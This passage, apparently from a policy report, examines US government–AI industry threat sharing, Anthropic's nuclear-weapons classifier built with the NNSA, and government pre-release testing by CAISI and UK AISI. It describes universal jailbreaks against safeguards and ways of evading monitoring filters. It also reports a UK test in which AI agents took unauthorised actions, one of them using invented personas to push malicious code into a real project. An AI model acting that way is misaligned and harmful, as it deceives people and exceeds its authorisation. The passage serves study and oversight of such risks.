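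The forum is still a private group, however. The government is not a member, and neither was xAI when the forum announced the agreement. Outsiders cannot tell how much the members share, since the forum does not appear to publish even a count of the reports. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a second group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans in August 2026 for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would deal with threats involving AI agents. If both succeed, a developer may have to report the same attack to two industry groups and then to the government.

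### What the cuts did to CISA

CISA would be the obvious agency to host an AI centre, but it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. By April 2026 its work with industry was at a "standstill", according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026). According to the same report, Andy Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, complained that federal policy did not make clear which agency was responsible for data centre security. Also in April, the White House proposed further cuts for 2027, and Underhill (2026), in *Trump’s Proposed CISA Cuts Spark Alarm Among Cybersecurity Experts*, reported warnings that they would reduce the sharing of threat information.

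An ISAC can run on members' fees, but government staff still have to read and answer its reports. They are hard to replace quickly because companies share information with officials they have come to know. Edward You's departure from the FBI's outreach to biologists raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

CISA remains partly involved. In July 2026 it created ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils in which officials and companies can discuss threats to critical infrastructure (services such as power, water and banking). Edwards (2026) notes in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that the framework draws on lessons from an earlier advisory council. The framework can initially run for two years. CISA also helps manage the Treasury's clearinghouse.

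The White House left CISA out of its AI task force in the autumn of 2026. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who said that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that recommended treating AI itself as critical infrastructure and making CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. That would at least make it clear to AI companies which agency to contact.

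### The June 2026 memorandum

The administration gave the task of protecting AI models mainly to the intelligence and defence agencies. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" through the NSA's AI Security Center. The officials in charge of these partnerships include no one from CISA or the FBI, the two agencies that had done most of the earlier public outreach.

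Partnerships between government security agencies and AI companies may involve sharing threat information, practising attacks on AI systems together and helping companies vet their staff. The agencies can also support security research that companies could not do alone and help protect data centres. Vetting could be especially valuable because a company can check a job applicant's references but has no way of knowing whether a foreign intelligence service has approached them.

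The memorandum singles out malicious distillation, a way of copying a model without breaking into anything. The copier opens accounts, asks the model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The accounts may look to the developer like hundreds of unrelated customers. Secret information is more immediately useful here than in most other forms of sharing, because an intelligence agency that knows who controls the accounts could tell the developer, which could close them the same day.

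The same memorandum makes the partnerships look less voluntary. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with AI companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to switch off or substantially alter a system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include threat intelligence sharing. If a company is in dispute with the Pentagon, any exchange of warnings under its contract could therefore depend on a temporary waiver.

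In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen sees the memorandum's contracts and security partnerships as incentives the government can use to influence companies whose technology it cannot build itself. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the memorandum responsibly. Trust also matters for threat sharing, because a company will be less candid about its weaknesses if it thinks an agency might use them in a contract dispute.

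### Do companies get enough back?

Critics complain that companies give the government a good deal of information and get little they can use in return. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that what agencies know about hostile groups' efforts to misuse AI will stay "locked behind highly classified walls". She thinks the problem is worse in biology than in cybersecurity, where attacks are common and companies already have ways to share at least unclassified information. No such arrangement between government and AI companies exists for biological threats. She proposes a centre where government and AI companies would combine what they know, and other research institutes have made similar proposals.

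More than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts behind *AI Security Priorities* agreed that this was a serious gap. Of all the measures they considered, they ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance and sixth for value for money. The paper also recommends that the government share classified threat intelligence with AI developers. Some of its authors sell security services and have disclosed that several recommendations could bring them business, but they do not list information sharing among these.

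The agencies reply that they often help in ways they cannot explain. Lenzner told the companies at FBI headquarters that the bureau tried to be "responsive even when we can't be transparent". Agencies have good reason to withhold details, because a detailed warning might expose an informant who told them of a plot. A company under attack may also care more about getting its systems back than about how the FBI knew where to look.

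This is a fair answer for a company that has already suffered an attack, but a much weaker one for a company trying to prevent misuse, which has to know what to look for. Its security team can do almost nothing with a warning that "a foreign state is interested in your model", but could investigate a list of 40 suspicious accounts in a morning. An agency can often supply such a list without revealing how it found the accounts, just as a cybersecurity centre passes on a server's address without naming the victim.

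Lists of this kind would work less well for biological threats. A developer deciding which questions its model should refuse needs to know which steps in making a weapon people still fail at, and that knowledge may be both classified and dangerous in itself. If it is classified, someone at the company would need a security clearance to receive it, and might not be allowed to tell the engineers who build the safeguards why they should change them.

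## The US nuclear security agency and Anthropic's filter for nuclear weapons questions

Much of what a developer would need to know to build a safeguard against nuclear weapons development is secret by law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a filter with help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. The filter, announced in August 2025, picks out conversations in which someone may be trying to develop a nuclear weapon. Early engagement with the agency changed what the company does, but there is little public evidence on how well the filter works.

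### Secret from the start

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person is a student who has never seen a secret document. People who communicate or receive such information can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that the information will be used to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

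Public sources can be enough to reveal secret nuclear weapons information. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from published information, and according to Zhang and Henderson the government classified his work. Three years later Howard Morland used interviews and public material to write an article on the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. The Energy Department sued, arguing that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had connected in print before, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. Language models are also good at combining scattered information, and Zhang and Henderson think a court could well treat a model's answer like Morland's article, though the ruling does not bind other courts.

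The Act lets some private companies hold these secrets, such as the contractors with security clearances that run the national laboratories. But cleared experts could not have shared them with Anthropic's engineers. The engineers could read everything Claude wrote about nuclear physics and still not know which parts would help someone build a bomb, because a dull technical detail might matter more than a passage that sounds alarming.

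The law also gives developers a reason to say little in public. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a company has warned that its models might reveal nuclear secrets, the government could cite the warning as evidence that the company had reason to expect harm. A developer that talks privately to the NNSA avoids the publicity but still faces legal risk, because the Energy Secretary can subpoena it if its model seems to be disclosing such information. The department therefore had some power over Anthropic while advising it, though there is no sign that it threatened the company.

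### Testing Claude in a secret setting

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its specialists red-teamed the model, which means they looked for weaknesses by attacking it, in this case by trying to get it to help with nuclear weapons. They worked in a top secret environment so they could ask the questions that worried them and compare the answers with what they knew. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such a setting before. The pilot later moved to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

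Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so the public does not know whether Claude ever gave the testers anything dangerous. The company told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to take part. A week before it revealed the tests, it had announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies, and experience of running a model in a top secret environment would be useful for that business. This may help explain why the company put so much effort into the safety work, though it doesn't make that work insincere.

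Neither the agency nor Anthropic could be fully open with the other. An official who told Anthropic that one of Claude's answers about weapons was correct might have confirmed a secret. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so it could not send the agency real conversations and ask which ones were worrying. Anthropic wrote that overcoming these limits on sharing information was harder than the technical work.

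### Building the filter

The NNSA's main contribution was a list of indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development and not nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed it to share the contents with Anthropic's team. The engineers could then learn what to look for without learning everything the agency knew about why it mattered. By Anthropic's account, the work went like this:

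1. The NNSA drew up the indicators, using what it had learned from a year of red teaming, and gave them to Anthropic with some example prompts.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email.
3. Anthropic used the NNSA's examples to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts of both kinds. No user had written any of them, so the company could share them freely with the agency.
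4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the filter and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the filter had labelled them correctly.
5. Anthropic adjusted the filter in response and repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts solved the privacy problem, but they made the test easier. Both the prompts and the filter were based on examples from the NNSA, so the prompts were unlikely to include a dangerous line of questioning that the agency had not thought of. It is also unclear how far Anthropic kept training and testing separate. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company used the prompts to train the filter as well as to test it, whereas Anthropic's own account mentions using them only for testing. If Anthropic tuned the filter on some of the prompts and then included them in the final score, the score would be too high.

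### What zero false alarms can mean

In this test, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Anthropic took the absence of false alarms to suggest that the filter would not flag legitimate teaching, medicine or research. How strongly the test supports that conclusion depends on how many harmless conversations it included.

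Anthropic's written account does not give the number of harmless prompts in the test, but it can be estimated. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the test had more than 300 prompts. The filter raised no false alarms, so its only errors were harmful conversations it missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful conversations, and these misses made up 3.8% of the whole test. Harmful conversations were therefore about 73% of the test (3.8 / 5.2). The other 27% would be about 80 prompts in a test of just over 300. Allowing for rounding and a somewhat larger test, there might have been 100.

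Statisticians have a shortcut for cases like this, called the rule of three. Suppose the filter wrongly flags a share p of harmless conversations. The chance that it passes n of them in a row without a false alarm is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

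For 80 harmless conversations, the limit is 3/80, or 3.75%. At that rate, a filter would wrongly flag 37,500 of every million harmless conversations. The table shows how the limit falls as the test gets bigger.

| Harmless test conversations, none flagged | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.75% | 37,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
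| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. They apply to harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, like those in the test. Most people ask Claude about other subjects, and their questions are much less likely to set off the filter. Still, the test could not distinguish a filter that almost never makes a mistake from one that wrongly flags one in thirty conversations with nuclear engineering students.

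The difference matters because real attempts to build a bomb must be very rare. Suppose there were ten among a million harmless nuclear conversations. The filter would catch nine or ten of them, but someone would have to pick them out from 37,500 false alarms at the highest plausible false-alarm rate, or from 100 at a rate of 0.01%. Improving the detection rate from 94.8% to 99% would matter much less than knowing which of these false-alarm rates is closer to the truth.

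### The filter on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the filter on some of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It described this as monitoring and did not say that the filter blocked answers.

Monitoring makes it less important that the filter misses 5.2% of harmful conversations. A persistent user can keep trying until one attempt gets past a filter that only blocks answers, but if the filter also alerts the company, each further attempt is another chance to notice him. The chance of missing two harmful conversations in a row is about 0.3% if the misses are independent. That assumption is optimistic, because a user who finds wording that the filter doesn't recognise can keep using it.

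In real use, the filter raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic dealt with these through a second step, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that people were just discussing the news. Anthropic did not say how many false alarms occurred, although it could probably give a total without revealing anything about weapons or individual users.

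The filter also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending Claude deliberately worrying prompts and did not know the filter was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because the testers had not written their prompts with this filter in mind, but they were still employees posing as dangerous users. Anthropic's announcement does not describe catching anyone who was really trying to build a weapon, though there may not have been any such users.

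### Other developers and later results

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the arrangement and called it a possible "blueprint" for any developer willing to work with the NNSA. It promised to share its approach through the industry's Frontier Model Forum. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily adopt the tool.

It is unclear whether any other company has adopted Anthropic's filter. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page describes joint work on nuclear and radiological risks but names no company that has done so. The only news item it lists is the Axios article from August 2025. This is weak evidence that nobody followed Anthropic, because the forum says it will release material from this work only after careful expert review. A company might also be using a similar filter and see no advantage in announcing it.

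Anthropic can put a filter between Claude and the user because it runs Claude on servers it controls. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't make people keep the filter. Zhang and Henderson consider downloadable models the more urgent problem, because nobody can recall one that turns out to contain weapons information. They also doubt that private conversations with the government, which may suit a handful of large companies, will work for smaller developers that later reach the same capability. They want the government to set clear thresholds and a regular process for having a model evaluated.

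There seem to be no updated public figures for the filter's performance. Anthropic has since listed the filter among its past projects with the Energy Department, when announcing plans for wider scientific work together. In March 2026, after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The review's effect on the nuclear work is not publicly known. Anthropic could presumably keep running the filter alone, but it would need the NNSA to tell it when the indicators were out of date.

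### Can anyone outside check it?

Outsiders can't see the NNSA's indicators, so they can't judge whether the agency chose the right ones. Critics of DES, by contrast, could at least examine the cipher. Someone who asks Claude a harmless question about reactors can't tell whether the filter has flagged it. If the agency's list is too broad, students and researchers may attract attention without finding out why.

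A published list of the indicators would show a would-be bomb-maker which questions to avoid, which is a good reason to keep it secret. The NNSA checked the labels, so Anthropic was not the only evaluator, but the NNSA also helped build the filter. A team with clearances that had no part in the project could write its own test conversations, including several thousand harmless ones, and publish only the totals. That would largely address the lack of independent testing without exposing the list.

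### Was there much to protect?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the filter is useful. The AI Now Institute's introduction to *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025) presents her view that Anthropic's promise is both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal them.

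The cases of Phillips and Morland are the best reply to this objection, because neither man had access to secret documents and the government still thought that what they had compiled was dangerous. A model trained on public text might do the same. But Phillips's case also gives a different reason to think the risk is small, because he had a design but no plutonium. He said he wanted to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. Zhang and Henderson likewise ask whether governments should put less effort into restricting information and more into blocking the later steps towards a weapon.

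The NNSA's testers are best placed to settle the argument because they know what Claude told them in 2024. The agency's decision to help build a filter suggests that the testers saw some risk, but it could equally have been a precaution against more capable models. On the public evidence, Khlaaf may be right that Claude had little to reveal at the time. The filter was still a reasonable precaution if it cost little to run and affected few innocent users, so the missing false-alarm figures matter.

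## Government testing of AI models before release

The NNSA tested one company's models for one kind of danger. CAISI and UK AISI test models from several developers, mainly for how much the models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Both try to test models before release, when the developer can still change the product without taking anything away from customers.

### The agreements

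In the autumn of 2023, the British government asked Anthropic about nine areas of safety, including red teaming and the sharing of information about models. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces the answers from the company's letter of October 5. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, governments and leading developers made a non-binding agreement to work together on testing new models. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute after the summit.

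In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. By that December the two institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model.

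Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. After the British change in February, Fortune (2025) quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, who feared that the government no longer saw bias and discrimination as a priority. When the American institute became CAISI in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as MeriTalk reported. His department told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The core work stayed much the same, so the new mission changed security testing less than Lutnick's speech suggested.

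NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, although Meta was not on the list.

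OpenAI and Anthropic also have voluntary agreements with UK AISI. UK AISI is in a weaker position than CAISI because it depends on companies in another country, whose government may have views about what they share.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins when the developer decides what to give the testers. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the monitor models that OpenAI uses to spot dangerous requests. Anthropic gave both institutes documents describing how its safeguards worked and the weaknesses it already knew about. It also supplied versions of Claude with every level of protection from none to full.

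Developers supply unprotected versions because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer. If a fully protected model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous questions, testers cannot tell from that result whether an unprotected version would answer 80 correctly or only five. Public safety depends on the protected model continuing to refuse if the number is 80, but the refusals matter much less if it is five.

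Unprotected versions also help testers attack the safeguards. Testers can start with an easy target and add the protections one at a time to see which one stops an attack. They can also compare the output of a partly successful attack with the unprotected model's answer to judge whether the attacker got anything useful.

CAISI leads the unclassified tests. The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of government can take part. As with the NNSA's tests of Claude, a specialist who knows how a real weapon works may be able to ask the most useful questions only in a classified setting. Many of the specialists belong to the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes, and they give regular feedback through it. Developers also have secrets to protect. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3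 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) notes that in March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential.

The testers then report their findings, the developer makes changes, and the testers test again. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week during this stage in 2025, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with its testers at critical times. The public does not know how much a developer's engineers learn about a classified result.

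Publication is the last step and the least settled. For o1, the two governments published a summary and a detailed technical report, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* introduces. Nine months later, on September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published their own account of the government tests, and the AI Security Institute and NIST referred readers to the companies' websites for the details.

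### What the testers found in 2025

The best-documented result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and a computer on someone's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new faults in it. Under certain conditions, these faults could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the faults harmless, but after more work they produced a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the faults within one business day.

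This case shows more clearly than the earlier ones how fast a repair can follow a warning. However, OpenAI does not say how long it takes to fix a similar fault reported by a stranger, so the speed cannot be compared. The finding also does not quite support testing before release. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it apparently found the faults by attacking the released product, when people were already using it.

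UK AISI's work with OpenAI ran from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on almost any harmful request, in this case requests about biology. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response to some, OpenAI changed the product; in response to others, it changed how it enforced its policies or trained its filters further. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

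OpenAI had switched off those bans for the testers, who also knew far more than an outsider would. The company rightly points out that a malicious user would have had much more trouble finding some of the weaknesses, but they still matter because an employee might leak the details or a patient attacker might eventually find them. OpenAI also arranged more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards. The British reports suggest that a specialist team with inside knowledge can still add something to testing on that scale.

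Anthropic asked both institutes to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to detect attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes tested several versions before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and continued afterwards. They found a range of weaknesses, some of which Anthropic patched individually, but one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards to address every weakness of that type. This was a bigger change than any OpenAI describes, although Anthropic doesn't report how many weaknesses the institutes found or how long the fixes took.

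Both accounts make the companies look responsible and the institutes look expert. Neither mentions a finding that the company disputed or decided not to fix, though there were probably some over a year of testing. The specific repairs are still good evidence that practice changed, particularly because the institutes endorsed the accounts and could have objected to a false one.

### What they found in 2026

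In a 2026 test of how well AI agents could carry out cyber tasks, UK AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of these actions. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using invented people to win over a maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm.

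UK AISI said the set-up did not reflect commercial use, so the 8% rate does not apply to ordinary customers. It is also not the rate for Mythos 5, because the 122 runs covered more than one model. The result is still more useful than another score on a set of questions, because it covers what the agents did while pursuing their goal. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the outcome. For an agent booking a flight, for example, they check whether it booked the right one and miss any serious mistake it made along the way.

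Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls, as well as the model's behaviour, had contributed to the episode. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. The pause was sensible because a test that reaches other people's software can do harm, but it also reduced outside testing just after outside testers had found something serious.

In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They did not need the company's agreement because anyone can download the model. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quoted their finding that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" offensive cyber operations. Testers can examine any downloadable model this way, but they cannot make its developer fix it.

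UK AISI seems to have found more weaknesses than CAISI in the leading American models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported faults that the companies did not publish, perhaps because they came from classified tests. But UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. Transformer puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan that the Associated Press apparently leaves out of its $10 million figure. Both outlets' comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million.

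### Forty evaluations and few reports

CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. The total includes tests done before and after release, and some of the models were still unreleased. CAISI did not list the evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how many examined an American model before release, or how many led the developer to change something.

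CAISI could publish a table showing the month of each test, how many days the testers had, how many serious faults they found and how many the developer had since fixed, without helping an attacker. Developers have fair reasons not to want a full report on an unreleased product, and nobody should publish instructions for getting around a safeguard.

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the White House implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting, reports that the White House also had CAISI take down its May announcement. CAISI continued to test models internally. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, was among those who told officials it was important to preserve CAISI's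 role.

The halt was partial. On November 24 NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, released on June 16, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July. Both are Chinese models that anyone can download. Khanna complained that even the reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. For information about American models, the ones the agreements were meant to open to government testers, the public now depends mainly on UK AISI and on what the developers choose to publish.

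The government keeps the rules for some of its tests secret. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on August 4 that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. The White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to hand over key documents. The classified threshold that the NSA's director applies to cyber capability may justify some of this secrecy, but the reasons for withholding how long a test lasts or whether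 a company may appeal are less clear.

### Where voluntary testing falls short

A company can leave a government tester out. The Financial Times reported that in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without letting UK AISI test it first. Only weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions. Anthropic said that in its own simulations, severely harmful actions had fallen from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1, but warned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. The improvement may well be real, but UK AISI, the obvious body to check it, could not do so before release.

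Anthropic may not have made this choice freely. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed, via Reuters, a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release. By October 11 the administration had dropped the request. Neither company had confirmed the story, but such a request would explain why UK AISI could test Mythos 5 and not its successor. If so, Washington was able to end and then restore an allied government's access through informal decisions.

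Lack of time is a less obvious problem. The public announcements of the American agreements include no promise of a minimum testing period. If unauthorised actions occur in 10 of every 122 runs, as in the Mythos 5 results, a team with time for only ten runs has about a 43% chance of seeing none ((112/122)^10). OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded from their work in 2025 that long collaborations find more than a single evaluation before launch.

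The developer also chooses which version to supply. After testing ends, it may keep training the model, change the filters or connect the model to new tools. Developers normally keep improving a product until launch, so the tested version can differ from the released one even if the company is honest. Testing after release can catch some of the differences, but by then customers are using the model.

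Testers have no power to stop a release, even when they find something serious. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. When the administration restricted Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but presidential advisers and cabinet members appear to have made the decision among themselves. UK AISI also lacks regulatory powers, but it has closer ties to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend British networks.

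CAISI's leadership has been too unstable to build comparable influence. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April 2026. Fall replaced him and resigned in July. The center still had no permanent director in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The move might at least give the testers' findings more influence.

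### Voluntary access or a legal duty

The best argument for voluntary access is that testers need help from the developer's engineers as well as the model. Testers work much faster if the engineers tell them where they suspect the defences are weak, and it is hard to write a law that makes engineers share their suspicions. If a regulator could delay a release or fine the company, any weakness an engineer mentioned might cost the company money, and its lawyers would want to read each answer before it went out. When testers have no such power, a company that admits a weakness usually faces only the work of fixing it.

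The record from 2025 fits this argument. Anthropic showed the testers the live scores its filters gave to each attempt, and OpenAI built special configurations for them as the work went on. A company doing only what the law required would be unlikely to have done either. But OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest relationships with CAISI, and both benefit from a reputation for safety. OpenAI said it expected such work to increase the adoption of AI. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how a more reluctant developer would behave. There is also nothing to compare it with, because no one has tried compulsory testing of the same companies.

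Critics of voluntary access can point to Mythos 5.1. Outside testing is most valuable when a model's predecessor has behaved badly, which may also be when a company or government has the most reason to avoid it. A legal duty would at least make refusal visible and give it consequences. It would also reduce the disadvantage careful companies face against careless ones, as mandatory screening would for DNA companies. But it might not have helped UK AISI, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and a British law on models sold in Britain might not have applied to it.

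Private audits are one possible alternative to government testing. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 under which outside firms will audit them, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit what these firms see or stop using them. Audits on these terms therefore have much the same weakness as voluntary government tests. A draft House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's advice, and would authorise $100 million for CAISI. A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

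OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems, under a single set of national rules and with a stronger CAISI. This would benefit the company, which would otherwise have to comply with the rules of a growing number of states. The proposal is still sensible, because no state knows as much about weapons as the NNSA or about foreign hackers as the NSA.

Government testing could combine legal requirements with voluntary cooperation. A law could require a developer to give government testers the version it intends to release, with safeguards they can remove, a fixed number of days before release. The weekly meetings, the lists of known weaknesses and the early prototypes could remain voluntary. Canada's biosafety regulator takes a similar approach, relying mostly on cooperation while retaining the power to impose penalties. Such a law would guarantee a basic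 test of reluctant companies' models and leave willing companies free to do more.

The United States had not adopted such a duty by late November 2026, when CAISI's page still described its agreements as voluntary. Trump's task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, which is different from requiring them to submit models for testing. The main advantage of the voluntary system has also weakened. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government blocked it. The test apparently had little to do with the decision, but the next company to hand over an unprotected model can't be sure of that.

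## Claude Mythos Preview and the US executive order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic warned US officials about Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a regular way for the government to see such models early. There was no known attack involving Mythos Preview at the time, though Anthropic had already caught attackers using another AI system to do most of the work of a cyberattack.

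### What Anthropic told officials

An accidental leak revealed the model's existence on March 26. Three days later, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that the model made large cyberattacks "much more likely" in 2026. NCT (2026), a small news site that relayed the story, called this the first known case of a frontier developer giving Washington such a warning about a specific unreleased model. The claim is hard to verify because other companies may have given warnings that never leaked.

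A Bloomberg story carried by the Miami Herald reported that Anthropic described the model's full capabilities to senior officials across the government before its limited release in early April. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed at a public event that the company had briefed the administration, according to Çelebi (2026), citing TechCrunch. Anthropic was suing the Defense Department at the time, but the lawsuit did not end its contact with the government.

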